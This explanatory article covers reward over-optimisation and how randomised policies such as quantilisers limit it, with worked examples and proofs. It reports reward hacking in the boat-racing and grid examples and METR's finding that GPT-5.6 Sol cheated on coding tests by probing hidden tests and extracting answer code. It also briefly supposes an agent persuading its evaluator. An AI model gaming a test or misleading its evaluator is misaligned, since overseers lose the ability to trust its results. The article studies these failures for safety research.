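# Randomised policies as a limit on reward over-optimisation

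## Proxy rewards and what goes wrong when they are maximised

Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want an artificial agent to achieve, so they give it a numerical score that roughly tracks their goal. As the agent gets better at raising the score, the result the designers care about usually improves too, up to a point. Past that point, the score keeps rising while the result gets worse, a failure called reward over-optimisation. One family of remedies has the agent choose partly at random instead of always taking the highest-scoring option. A quantiliser, for instance, draws at random from the highest-scoring fraction of a set of choices that its designers trust. Such rules sacrifice some of the score to reduce the chance of choosing an option whose score is badly wrong.

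### Agents, policies and the two rewards

In this literature, an agent is a program that makes choices in an environment. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position of every boat on a race track or the text of a conversation so far, and the agent takes an action, such as turning left or writing the next word. A policy is the rule that picks the action. A fixed policy always picks the same action in the same state. A randomised policy assigns a probability to each available action and draws one according to those probabilities, so two runs from the same starting state can go differently. The same terms apply when the agent chooses a whole plan or answer at once.

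In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more of it. The word "reward" can refer to two different numbers. The true reward expresses what the designer wants the agent to achieve, and the agent does not see it directly. The proxy reward is the score that the agent sees and optimises. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, call the proxy reward the observed reward because they also consider faults in the channel that carries it, such as when a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower.

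The true reward and the proxy reward can agree over most of what an agent ordinarily does and still diverge when the proxy is strongly optimised. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the true reward minus the proxy reward, and describes how it arises when developers train language models on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its prediction becomes the score. Early in training, higher scores correspond to better answers. Strong optimisation then moves the language model towards kinds of output that were rare in the second model's training data, where the score is least reliable. The paper connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

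### The boat in the lagoon

The usual illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route. The game does not directly reward finishing the course. The researchers assumed that the points would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark.

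The agent found an isolated lagoon with room to turn in a large circle, and it learned to time its circling to knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The learning algorithm had worked correctly. DeepMind (2020) later explained that the points for hitting targets along the way had changed the optimal policy, so that going in circles earned the best score. A stronger learning algorithm would have circled more efficiently. Everitt and colleagues draw the situation as a track on which the observed and true rewards agree along most routes, except for one loop where the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero. Agreement on the other routes does not help, because the agent compares routes by observed reward alone. A route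 with an inflated reward therefore has an advantage over every accurately scored route, and a thorough search will find it.

Clark and Amodei considered learning from human demonstrations as one remedy. They pointed out that the vast majority of people would try to complete the course, so an agent that imitated people would do the same. This is the idea behind a base distribution, which is a trusted distribution over choices from which a method departs by a limited amount. It can come from human demonstrations or from a reference model, which in language-model training is commonly the model before reward training began.

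The density ratio measures how far a policy departs from the base distribution. For each choice, it is the policy's probability of making that choice divided by the base distribution's. If one human run in a thousand ended in the lagoon (an invented figure) and the trained agent went there on every run, the density ratio for the lagoon would be 1,000. A policy that copies the base distribution has a ratio of 1 for every choice. Since probabilities add up to one, a policy can raise the ratio for some choices only by lowering it for others. A policy that always makes the same rare choice has the largest possible ratio for that choice.

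*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned a small grid version of a boat race into text and had several language models play it without telling them the goal. GPT-5-mini fell into a loop between two cells, repeatedly stepping onto an arrow tile to collect its reward and then back off. It averaged 9.43 in observed reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, averaged 24.07. GPT-5-mini was therefore stuck in a habit that earned little reward, whereas the CoastRunners agent's loop in the lagoon scored higher than honest racing. This difference matters for remedies, because holding an agent back from the maximum reward does not help if it never got near that maximum.

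### Why the top score is usually too high

Even without a loophole, ordinary measurement error is enough to make the top-scoring option look better than it is. Economists call this the winner's curse. In *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler (1988) traces the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield who wrote about it in 1971. When several companies bid for the drilling rights to a piece of land, the rights are worth the same to all of them, but each company relies on its own experts' estimate of that value. The estimates are right on average, but some are far too high and some far too low, and the company with the highest estimate tends to make the highest bid. The winner is therefore likely to have overestimated what the rights are worth.

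Thaler reports an experiment by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson that shows how strong the effect can be. They ran 48 auctions among business students for jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. The students' estimates of the value averaged $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. The winners overpaid even though the students as a group undervalued the jars, because an auction selects the highest bid.

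Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect without rival bidders, for a single decision maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation one. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. The highest averages 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten, so the overestimate grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly.

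Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a proof that takes two steps and does not depend on the shape of the errors. Compare the option with the highest estimate to the option that is truly best:

- The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, because otherwise it would not have come out on top.
- The chosen option has a true value no higher than that of the truly best option, by definition.

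An option's overestimate is its estimated value minus its true value. If we choose the option with the highest estimate, its overestimate is at least as large as that of the truly best option. When the estimates are unbiased, the truly best option's overestimate averages zero, so the chosen option's overestimate averages zero or more.

The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, since a clearly better option will usually have the highest estimate even without an error in its favour. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation mistake that a reader found, and shows that the effect shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation of error apart, the expected overestimate is 0.54 instead of 0.22. At two standard deviations, it is 0.21 instead of 0.05.

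An optimiser can choose well and still overestimate the value of its choice. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, makes this point about the textbook case, where the mistake is expecting too much from the decision. If three options have equal value and equally noisy estimates, taking the one with the highest estimate leads to disappointment, but the choice is no worse than either alternative. The curse leads to worse choices only when the errors differ from those in this example.

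One such difference is unequal reliability. An option whose value is hard to estimate is more likely to get an extreme estimate, high or low, so the top of a ranking fills up with such options. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation of what such options are worth, which pulls the less reliable estimates further towards that expectation. Ben-Haim agrees that this removes the curse but asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. Often nobody has them for a new kind of plan or answer.

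The lagoon case is more serious because the error in its score was systematic, so averaging over more races would not have removed it. Everitt and colleagues stress that the agent got a high observed reward and a very low true reward every time it circled. The error was also as large as anything at stake in the game, enough to put a lost race above a finished one. The winner's curse explains why the option a maximiser picks should be expected to turn out worse than its score. How much worse depends on how large the errors can get and whether the search can find the options that have them.

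### A test score with three readings

Current language models provide many examples of a score diverging from its purpose. In June 2026, METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a person needs for the task. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

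METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one case, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

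METR usually marks such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving the attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement.

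Here the proxy reward is passing the automatic check, and the true reward is solving the task as its designers intended. The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, and the entire difference comes from runs in which the two rewards disagreed. METR could mark such runs down only where it detected the cheating. It also warns that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't depend on the model alone. METR has since extended the task suite behind these figures, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Cheating is not limited to one model. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built a benchmark for it, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives cheating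 rates from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok.

### Ten thousand plans

In an invented example, an agent has to pick one of 10,000 plans. The base distribution gives each plan a probability of 1 in 10,000. Each plan has a score, which is the proxy reward, and a true value. For 9,999 of the plans, the score equals the true value, and these values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The remaining plan has a flaw that the score doesn't reflect, so it scores 2 although its true value is −100.

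The first agent ignores the score and draws a plan at random. The 9,999 sound plans are worth 0.5 on average, or 4,999.5 in total. The flawed plan reduces the total to 4,899.5, so the average true value across all 10,000 plans is about 0.49. The flaw lowers the average by only about a hundredth of a point, because the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing the plan that does 100 points of damage.

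An agent that maximises the score picks the flawed plan, since 2 is more than 1, and gets −100 every time. Its density ratio is 10,000 for the flawed plan and zero for every other plan.

Testing the score beforehand would probably not have revealed the error, because someone who compared score with true value on 100 randomly drawn plans would have had a 99 percent chance of finding perfect agreement. The direction of the error also matters. Had the flawed plan scored 0.3, the maximiser would have passed over it and taken a plan worth 1, while the random draw would have fared exactly as before. Errors affect a maximiser only when they lift a plan to the top of the ranking, in which case it is certain to choose that plan.

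A designer would want neither agent. The random draw ignores a score that is exactly right about 9,999 plans and could lead it to one worth 1. The maximiser relies entirely on the score and loses everything because of a single error in it. Many policies between these two extremes favour high-scoring plans without always choosing the highest. How far can such a policy improve on 0.49 towards 1 before the growing chance of drawing the flawed plan cancels the gain?

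## When a random choice beats the best fixed choice

Spreading probability over several high-scoring plans can beat the best fixed choice only when the agent has no belief it trusts about where the errors are and is meant to guard against every arrangement of errors that might occur. For anyone with a settled belief of this kind, no random choice does better than the best fixed one. Suppose the designer of the agent with 10,000 plans suspected that the highest-scoring plan was the flawed one. She could tell the agent to take the second-ranked plan, which is worth 1, and no random draw from the list would do better.

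### A mixture is never better than its best part

Suppose an agent chooses among n options and, given everything it believes, expects a true reward of vᵢ from option i. A randomised policy takes option i with probability pᵢ, so its expected true reward is a weighted average:

p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ ≤ the largest of v₁, …, vₙ

The inequality holds because the probabilities add up to one, and replacing every v with the largest cannot lower the sum. If one option is worth 0.9 and another 0.6, choosing between them with a fair coin is worth 0.75 on average, which is 0.15 less than always choosing the first. The coin does as well as the best fixed choice only when both options tie for best.

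Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016) prove a more general version in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*. Their decision maker has a randomising device that is independent of everything uncertain in the problem. If she knows the relevant probabilities and judges options by expected utility, mixing two options never beats the better of the two.

They also find cases where a random choice beats the best fixed one. In one example, a manager must pick one of five projects. She measures a project's risk as its average squared shortfall below its own mean, minus that mean, so lower numbers are better. Her best single project has a risk of −0.53, but a lottery that gives one project an 81 percent chance and another 19 percent has a risk of −0.69, even though each of those projects alone has a risk above −0.53. The one-line proof fails here because mixing projects changes the mean from which she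 measures shortfalls, so the lottery's risk is not the weighted average of the two projects' risks. The proof does hold for an agent judged by its expected true reward.

### The faulty machines

In this invented case, the agent has no belief to rely on. There are n machines, each with a score of 1, but q of them are faulty and return 0, while the rest return 1. The agent knows how many machines are faulty but not which ones.

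A fixed choice could be one of the faulty machines, so the most it can guarantee is 0. An agent that picks a machine uniformly at random gets a working one with probability 1 − q/n, so it averages that much wherever the faults are. With 100 machines and five faults, the average is 0.95. This is a worst-case guarantee, meaning that the average over the agent's random draw meets the bound for every pattern of errors the assumption allows.

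No other way of drawing guarantees a higher average than a uniform draw. If the agent favours some machines over others, then in the worst case the q faulty machines are the ones it favours most. Their combined probability is at least q/n, because their average probability can't be lower than the average over all the machines, 1/n. For instance, an agent that draws from only ten of the 100 machines could average 0.5, if all five faulty machines are among those ten.

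This doesn't contradict the averaging argument. Under any belief about which five of the 100 machines are faulty, the machines' chances of working average 0.95, so at least one machine has a chance of 0.95 or more, and an agent with that belief can choose it. But under a different belief, that machine could be faulty. Unlike any fixed choice, the uniform draw has a 0.95 chance of working under every belief. If the agent thinks each machine is equally likely to be faulty, every fixed choice also has a 0.95 chance of working, and the draw adds nothing.

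Whether to randomise therefore depends on the standard the agent uses to judge its options. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) similarly concludes that a planner choosing between two actions without knowing which is better may or may not benefit from mixing them, depending on the planner's decision criterion.

The guarantee also holds only on average over draws, so five runs in every hundred still end at a faulty machine and earn nothing. The size of the loss matters too. If a faulty machine gave the agent −100 instead of 0, the uniform draw would average −4.05, and the agent would do better to leave all the machines alone.

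### The errors must not follow the draw

The result for the machines depends on the order of moves. The agent first chooses a probability for each machine. An opponent who knows these probabilities then places the faults. The agent draws a machine and collects its payment only after the faults are in place, so the opponent can't use the outcome of the draw.

If the opponent could wait for the draw, the advantage would disappear. He would watch the agent walk up to machine 37 and disable it, and a single fault would be enough to hold the agent to 0 on every run. Writing r(i) for what machine i pays under a given pattern of faults, the two cases are:

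- Faults placed before the draw: the minimum, over all patterns, of the average of r(i) over draws = 1 − q/n
- Faults placed after the draw: the average, over draws, of the minimum of r(i) over all patterns = 0

The agent's random choice must be independent of the faults, whichever comes first. An opponent who can predict the output of the agent's random number generator can place the faults a year in advance and still hit the right machine. A draw made before the faults appear still gives full protection if nothing that causes the faults depends on it. Delage and colleagues therefore assume an independent randomising device. They point to a parallel in game theory, where a leader who commits to a randomised plan can gain against a follower who learns the probabilities but not which plan is carried out. Researchers use such games to plan security.

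An error in a proxy reward may exist regardless of what the agent chooses, or it may depend on that choice. The scoring of the CoastRunners lagoon was wrong whether or not a particular boat went there, so a random choice of route could have avoided it. But if an agent draws a plan at random and then works to persuade its human evaluator that the plan is good, the error appears in whichever plan it drew, so the random draw offers no protection.

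### Ellsberg's urns and Raiffa's coin

Economists have argued about the same problem, for bets whose odds nobody knows, since Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). The paper took up the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which has numerical probabilities, and uncertainty, which does not. Later writers often call such uncertainty "ambiguity".

Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, describes Ellsberg's thought experiment. One urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and another holds 50 of each. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather bet on the second urn. No belief about the first urn's ratio supports preferring the second urn for both colours, since a person who thinks the chance of drawing red is below 50% must think the chance of drawing black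 is above 50%.

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, replied in the same year that tossing a coin removes the difference between the urns. The player bets on red in the first urn if the coin lands heads and on black if it lands tails. Whichever ball comes out, the player has a 50 percent chance of being right, as with the second urn. The bet has the same structure as the machine example with two machines and one fault.

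Delage and colleagues extend the example to an urn with K possible colours in unknown proportions. The player names a colour and draws a ball, losing $1 if the colours match and winning $1 if they don't. Every ball might have the colour the player names, so any fixed choice could be certain to lose. A player who picks the colour by rolling a fair K-sided die wins with probability (K − 1)/K whatever the proportions, or nine times in ten with ten colours. They use this game to prove that, for any ambiguity-averse risk measure that meets a mild continuity condition, a random decision beats every fixed one in some decision problem.

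The theorem shows that such problems exist, but not that most problems are like this. The same paper also identifies a large class of problems where randomising gains nothing because the decision maker can blend her options and her measure of risk favours blending. For example, an investor who is unsure about two funds can put half her money in each, so she gains nothing by tossing a coin to choose between them. An agent that must carry out one plan or give one answer usually can't blend its options, and a random draw is a partial substitute.

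Their project example gives a sense of how large the gain can be. This time, the manager does not know the projects' exact chances of success. The true probabilities may differ from her estimates, with more room for error in the projects that look more profitable, but there is a limit on the total error across all five. Her best fixed choice has a worst-case expected value of $0.50 million. If she draws the third, fourth and fifth projects with probabilities of 47, 30 and 23 percent, the worst case rises to $1.48 million. On its own, each of these three projects could be certain to lose money. In the mixture, the largest possible error in any one of them lowers the average by about $0.83 million, so an opponent gains almost nothing by choosing one target over another. (The paper attributes the $0.50 million to the fifth project, but its formula gives that figure for the first, which is the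 safest.)

*The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction* (2020) compares randomised and fixed plans for disrupting an opponent's network, measuring risk as the average loss in the worst cases. In tests on samples not used for planning, the randomised plans always had lower risk. However, the comparison covers only cases where randomising had already improved the result by at least 1 percent on the samples used for planning, so it doesn't show how often randomising helps.

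Critics of Raiffa's argument include Saito, who points out that a player can evaluate the coin toss in two ways. If she considers each ball colour in turn, she has a fifty-fifty chance of winning whichever colour is drawn. If she considers each side of the coin in turn, she still holds a bet with unknown odds after either heads or tails. Saito's model gives the first view a weight of δ, between 0 and 1, and the second a weight of 1 − δ. For the faulty machines, the uniform draw is worth 1 − q/n under the first view and 0 under the second, so its overall value is δ(1 − q/n).

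Saito considers both views legitimate and says the choice between them depends on the player's beliefs. He adds that the second makes more sense for someone who thinks the colour of the ball is settled after the toss. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (Akita and Nakamura, 2025) makes timing central to its model. A draw made after the state of the world is fixed evens out the payoffs across states, whereas a draw made beforehand leaves the person holding an ambiguous bet whatever the outcome. For an artificial agent, the choice between the views depends on a matter of fact, namely whether anything that causes the errors can depend on the draw. If nothing can, the first view is right.

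Another difficulty is that the agent has to abide by the result of the draw. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, note that a person who dislikes ambiguity will want to toss the coin again as soon as it has landed, because she now faces the kind of bet she was trying to avoid. Similarly, an agent that repeated its worst-case analysis after drawing machine 37 would find that the machine might pay 0 and draw again, and it would do the same after every draw. Delage and colleagues suggest handing the decision to a third party or agreeing to a penalty for departing from the draw. The designer of a software agent can program it to act on its first draw.

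Kuzmics and colleagues also tested how people respond to Raiffa's argument. Their subjects could bet on white in an urn with 49 white and 51 red balls, or on green or yellow in an urn with unknown proportions of the two. Some subjects had a fourth option, in which a third party would toss a coin after the draw and bet on green or yellow for them. That option wins 50 percent of the time whatever the second urn contains, while white wins 49 percent of the time. Yet only 26 percent chose the coin, and 37 percent chose white. In another group, which first watched a short video explaining the hedge, 67 percent chose the coin.

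Another group watched both that video and one that evaluated the toss by its two sides, as in Saito's second view. In this group, 55 percent chose the coin and 23 percent chose white. Among people who saw both videos but had to imagine the coin, 58 percent chose white. The gap between 23 and 58 percent fits the idea that people want a hedge but cannot hold themselves to one, although the researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing the data. The groups were also small, with 44 to 60 people each.

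### Lowering the bar and drawing at random

Everitt and colleagues apply this reasoning to agents with corrupt rewards. Their agent first visits every state, then sets a threshold and picks at random among the states whose observed reward reaches it. They prove a limit on its regret, which is the shortfall in true reward compared with the best agent that knows the environment. Unlike a maximiser, their agent accepts states with less than the highest observed reward and also chooses at random among the states it accepts, and the benefits of these two changes are easy to confuse.

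Suppose there are 100 states with true rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, at 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. The observed reward is correct everywhere except in one state, picked at random, where it is 1. An agent that maximises observed reward always goes to that state. Since that state could be any of the 100, the agent's true reward averages 0.5.

An agent that draws at random from the states with the ten highest observed rewards has a one in ten chance of picking the false one, and it averages about 0.91. The fixed rule "take the state in second place" averages 0.99, because second place almost always belongs to the best state. Drawing from the top ten is a mixture of ten fixed rules, from "take first place" to "take tenth place". The first rule averages 0.5 and the others between 0.91 and 0.99, and by the averaging argument the mixture can't do better than the best of them. The whole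 improvement over the maximiser comes from accepting states below first place, and the randomness lowers the average by 0.08 compared with always taking second place.

A fixed rule can beat the draw even if we don't know exactly how many errors there are, as long as the errors sit at the very top of the ranking and the rule picks a low enough place. If two random states falsely showed 1, "take second place" would fall back to 0.5 and the draw from the top ten would average about 0.87, but "take tenth place" would average 0.92.

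A random choice can beat every fixed choice when the error can depend on the agent's rule. Suppose an adversary who knows the rule can give any one state a false score. If the rule is to take the tenth-ranked state, the adversary can score the worst state so that it ranks tenth, and the agent gets 0.005. The same attack works against a rule that takes any other fixed rank. If the agent instead draws at random from the top ten, the adversary can put the worst state in only one of the ten places.

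| Rule | One random state falsely shows 1 | One false score, placed to do the most damage |
|---|---|---|
| Take first place | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| Take second place | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| Take tenth place | 0.91 | 0.005 |
| Draw from the top ten | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Everitt and colleagues write that if the environment chose the corrupt states at random, "randomisation would achieve nothing". This is right about the random draw alone, because some fixed rule does at least as well, but wrong as a comparison between their agent and a maximiser, since the agent's 0.91 is far better than the maximiser's 0.5.

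They explain the remark by analogy with Quicksort, a method for sorting lists. Quicksort picks one item, puts the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, and then sorts each part the same way. If it always picks the first item, a list that is already in order is the worst input, because each split separates only one item from the rest. Sorting 1,000 items then takes 499,500 comparisons, against about 11,000 on average for a list in random order. Shuffling the list first removes this weakness. No particular list is then slow to sort on average, although an unlucky shuffle can still make the sort slow, and shuffling a list that was already in random order achieves nothing.

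The analogy also shows that a worst case can occur without anyone intending it. Lists that are already in order are common, and nobody arranges them to slow a program down. Fixed rules for choosing among scores can have a similar problem. For example, if sellers learn that a buyer always takes the product with the second-highest rating, they have a reason to inflate their ratings to that level.

Everitt and colleagues also support the analogy with a less convincing point. They observe that in cases like the boat race, the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers, and they say this would be very unlikely if corruption were random. But in the calculation above, the corrupt state was random, and the maximiser still preferred it every time because its false score was the highest on the list. This is unlikely only if the false score is random too. If it were drawn evenly from 0 to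 1, the corrupt state would score highest about once in 200 cases, and the maximiser would average 0.99.

Spreading probability widely is also of no use if most of the options share the same error. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, an honest one with a true reward slightly below 1 and a corrupt one with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One action leads to the honest state and all the others lead to the corrupt one. With 100 actions, an agent that picks an action at random reaches the corrupt state 99 times in 100, while an agent that picks between the two states at random reaches it half the time. The machines avoided this problem because each had its own fault, but long plans and written answers do not come as a list of separate options. A designer who wants to draw among them must decide how much probability each one deserves before taking the score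 into account.

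## Quantilisers: drawing at random from the top of a trusted distribution

A quantiliser uses a score to select the top-scoring part of a base distribution of plans or answers, then draws from that part at random in proportion to the base probabilities. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the method in *Quantilizers* (2016). MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent whose only task is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. If the base distribution describes what human traders do, plans that crash the market are rare in it. A quantiliser may choose them more often than the traders do, but only up to a fixed limit, however profitable they look.

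### Ranking the choices and keeping the top fraction

Write D(a) for the base probability of a choice a, U(a) for its proxy reward, and q for a number greater than 0 and at most 1. The agent ranks the choices by U and works down from the top, adding up their base probabilities until it reaches q. It then draws from this top portion in proportion to the base probabilities. In the exact definition that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, uses, the quantiliser's probability Q(a) is:

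- D(a)/q for a choice that lies wholly inside the top fraction q
- the remaining probability for a choice that straddles the boundary
- 0 for every choice below the boundary

Suppose three answers score 9, 6 and 2 and have base probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A quantiliser with q = 0.4 picks the best answer with probability 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Only 0.2 of the second answer's 0.3 fits into the top 40 percent, so its probability is also 0.5, and the worst answer's is 0. If the best answer scored 9,000 instead of 9, none of these probabilities would change, because the quantiliser uses only the order of the scores.

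At q = 1, the quantiliser exactly imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action the base distribution can produce. An agent that can sample from the base distribution but can't compute its probabilities can still approximate a 0.1-quantiliser, for instance by drawing 1,000 candidates and picking one of the best 100 at random.

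### Hidden costs grow at most 1/q times

A quantiliser's density ratio never exceeds 1/q. The ratio is 1/q for choices wholly inside the top fraction, 0 for those below it, and between the two for a choice on the boundary, because only part of that choice fits. In the example with three answers, the limit is 1/0.4 = 2.5, and the second answer, which is on the boundary, has a ratio of 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7.

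Let the hidden cost c(a) be the proxy reward of a choice minus its true reward, and suppose that hidden costs are never negative, so that a choice may be worse than its score but never better. Writing E_Q and E_D for averages under the quantiliser and the base distribution:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) E_D[c]

The inequality replaces each Q(a) with D(a)/q, which is at least as large. This can't lower the sum, because no cost is negative. If the hidden cost averages at most k under the base distribution, the quantiliser's average is therefore at most k/q, and its average true reward is at least

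E_Q[U] − k/q

As MIRI summarises the result, a 0.1-quantiliser does at most 10 times as much harm on average as following the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantiliser at most 100 times as much. The designer needs only a limit on the base distribution's average harm, and does not have to know which choices do hidden harm or what kind. The bound applies to a single draw, and repeated draws can weaken the protection.

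### No other rule guarantees more

Other policies also favour high scores while staying near a base distribution, but Taylor's optimality theorem distinguishes the quantiliser from them. A commenter on the introductory post *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of the work, more than the general idea of keeping a policy close to a safe one.

The proof first finds the worst-case average cost of any given policy. Let t be the policy's largest density ratio. An adversary who knows the policy's probabilities can place hidden costs anywhere, as long as they average k under the base distribution. He does the most damage by putting the entire cost on the choice with ratio t. If the base distribution makes this choice once in 1,000 draws and k is 0.01, its cost can be as high as 10. A policy that makes the choice once in 50 draws has a ratio of 20 and an average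 cost of 10/50 = 0.2, which is 20 times k. In general, the worst-case cost is exactly t × k, because the calculation for quantilisers, with t in place of 1/q, shows that it cannot be higher. If the policy ever makes a choice that the base distribution never makes, the adversary can give that choice any cost, so there is no guarantee.

To get the highest average score without letting any density ratio exceed t, a policy must give the top-ranked choice t times its base probability, which is the most the limit allows, then do the same for each next choice until the probabilities add up to one. Any other policy gives probability to a lower-scoring choice while some higher-scoring choice is still below its limit, so shifting probability to the higher-scoring choice would raise the average. The resulting policy covers exactly the top 1/t of the base distribution, so it is the quantiliser with q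 = 1/t.

So for every level of worst-case cost, a quantiliser achieves the highest average score, which means that some quantiliser has the highest guaranteed true reward. It may be the one with q = 1, which is the base distribution itself. If all choices score the same, departing from the base distribution adds risk without raising the score. The uniform draw among 100 equally scored machines, a few of which have unknown faults, is an example.

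Many algorithms that combine imitation with optimisation add to the proxy reward a bonus for resembling the demonstrations, then put all their probability on the single choice with the highest total. Carey argues that this bonus does not limit the loss when the choices form a continuum, because any single choice then has a base probability of zero.

The theorem also explains why a quantiliser keeps the highest scores, even though they are the most suspicious. The adversary may put the costs anywhere in the ranking, so discarding the top lowers the average score without lowering the worst-case cost. A designer who knows that errors are concentrated at the top can do better by using that information, which the theorem doesn't assume.

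### The 10,000 plans again

In the earlier example, 9,999 of the 10,000 plans have correct scores between 0 and 1, and the flawed one scores 2 but is worth −100. Its score is therefore 102 too high, an error that averages 0.0102 over all the plans.

| q | Plans in the draw | Average score | Average hidden cost | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.0102 | 0.49 |
| 0.14 | 1,400 | 0.93 | 0.073 | 0.86 |
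| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.102 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.005 | 1.02 | −0.015 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 2 | 102 | −100 |

At q = 0.1, the quantiliser draws from the flawed plan and the best 999 sound ones. The sound plans average 0.95, for a total of about 949, and the flawed plan subtracts 100, which leaves an average of 0.85 per plan. At q = 0.01, the 99 sound plans total about 98.5, which is less than the 100 the flawed plan subtracts.

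For values of q that leave many plans in the draw, the average true value is close to

1 − q/2 − 0.0101/q

The term q/2 is the loss from accepting plans below the best, and 0.0101/q is the loss from sometimes drawing the flawed one. Lowering q reduces the first loss and increases the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at q ≈ 0.14, where the average true value is about 0.86. This closes nearly three quarters of the gap between a random draw, which averages 0.49, and an agent with perfect information, which would get 1. Below q ≈ 0.02, the quantiliser does worse than an agent that ignores the score.

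The bound is exact here because the flawed plan is at the top of the ranking, which is the worst case. But it limits only the average loss. At q = 0.14, the quantiliser draws the flawed plan once in 1,400 runs and loses the full 100 when it does, whereas the random draw picks that plan once in 10,000 runs.

### Setting q

A designer who knows k can choose the q that maximises the guarantee, E_Q[U] − k/q. In the example with 10,000 plans, she would choose q ≈ 0.14, without needing to know which plan is flawed. More generally, if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the guarantee is 1 − q/2 − k/q and the best q is the square root of 2k. Once k reaches 0.5, the best q is 1, so she should imitate the trusted distribution.

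Choosing a very small q is seldom worthwhile, because the average score usually rises slowly while the limit on cost rises in proportion to 1/q. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the top tenth averages about 1.8, the top hundredth 2.7 and the top thousandth 3.4. Over the same range, the limit on cost rises from 10 to 1,000 times k.

A moderate mistake about k does limited harm. If the designer of the agent with 10,000 plans thought k was a tenth of its real value, she would choose q ≈ 0.04 and get about 0.74. If she thought it was ten times its real value, she would choose q ≈ 0.45 and get about 0.75. But a designer who assumed k was zero would have no reason to stop short of the maximum and would get −100.

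A designer can easily estimate k as zero from tests when the cost comes from a rare disaster. If 100 randomly drawn plans are all sound, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 percent of plans are flawed. If a flaw can cost at most 1, this gives a k of at most 0.03 and a q of about 0.24. If a flaw can cost 102, the same tests only show that k is below about 3, and pure imitation gives the best guarantee. She would need more than 600 clean tests before anything else gave a better one.

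Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, argues that designers should derive q from a measurement of how reliable the agent's knowledge of the true reward is, rather than from a tolerated cost, because they know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. For each policy, the agent holds a probability distribution over the policy's true value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Designers compare these distributions with the correct values for examples held out of training. The error on each example is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the agent gave to the correct value, so a low density gives a large error.

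The designers turn these results into a generalisation bound, an upper limit B on the average error over the base distribution. From there, the proposal reuses Taylor's arithmetic:

1. Add a constant C that is large enough to keep every error from being negative. The average under the base distribution is then at most B + C.
2. For any new policy, let q be one divided by its largest density ratio. The average under that policy is at most (B + C)/q.
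3. Consider every possible true reward function that respects this limit, and find the lowest average true reward that the policy could get under any of them.
4. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

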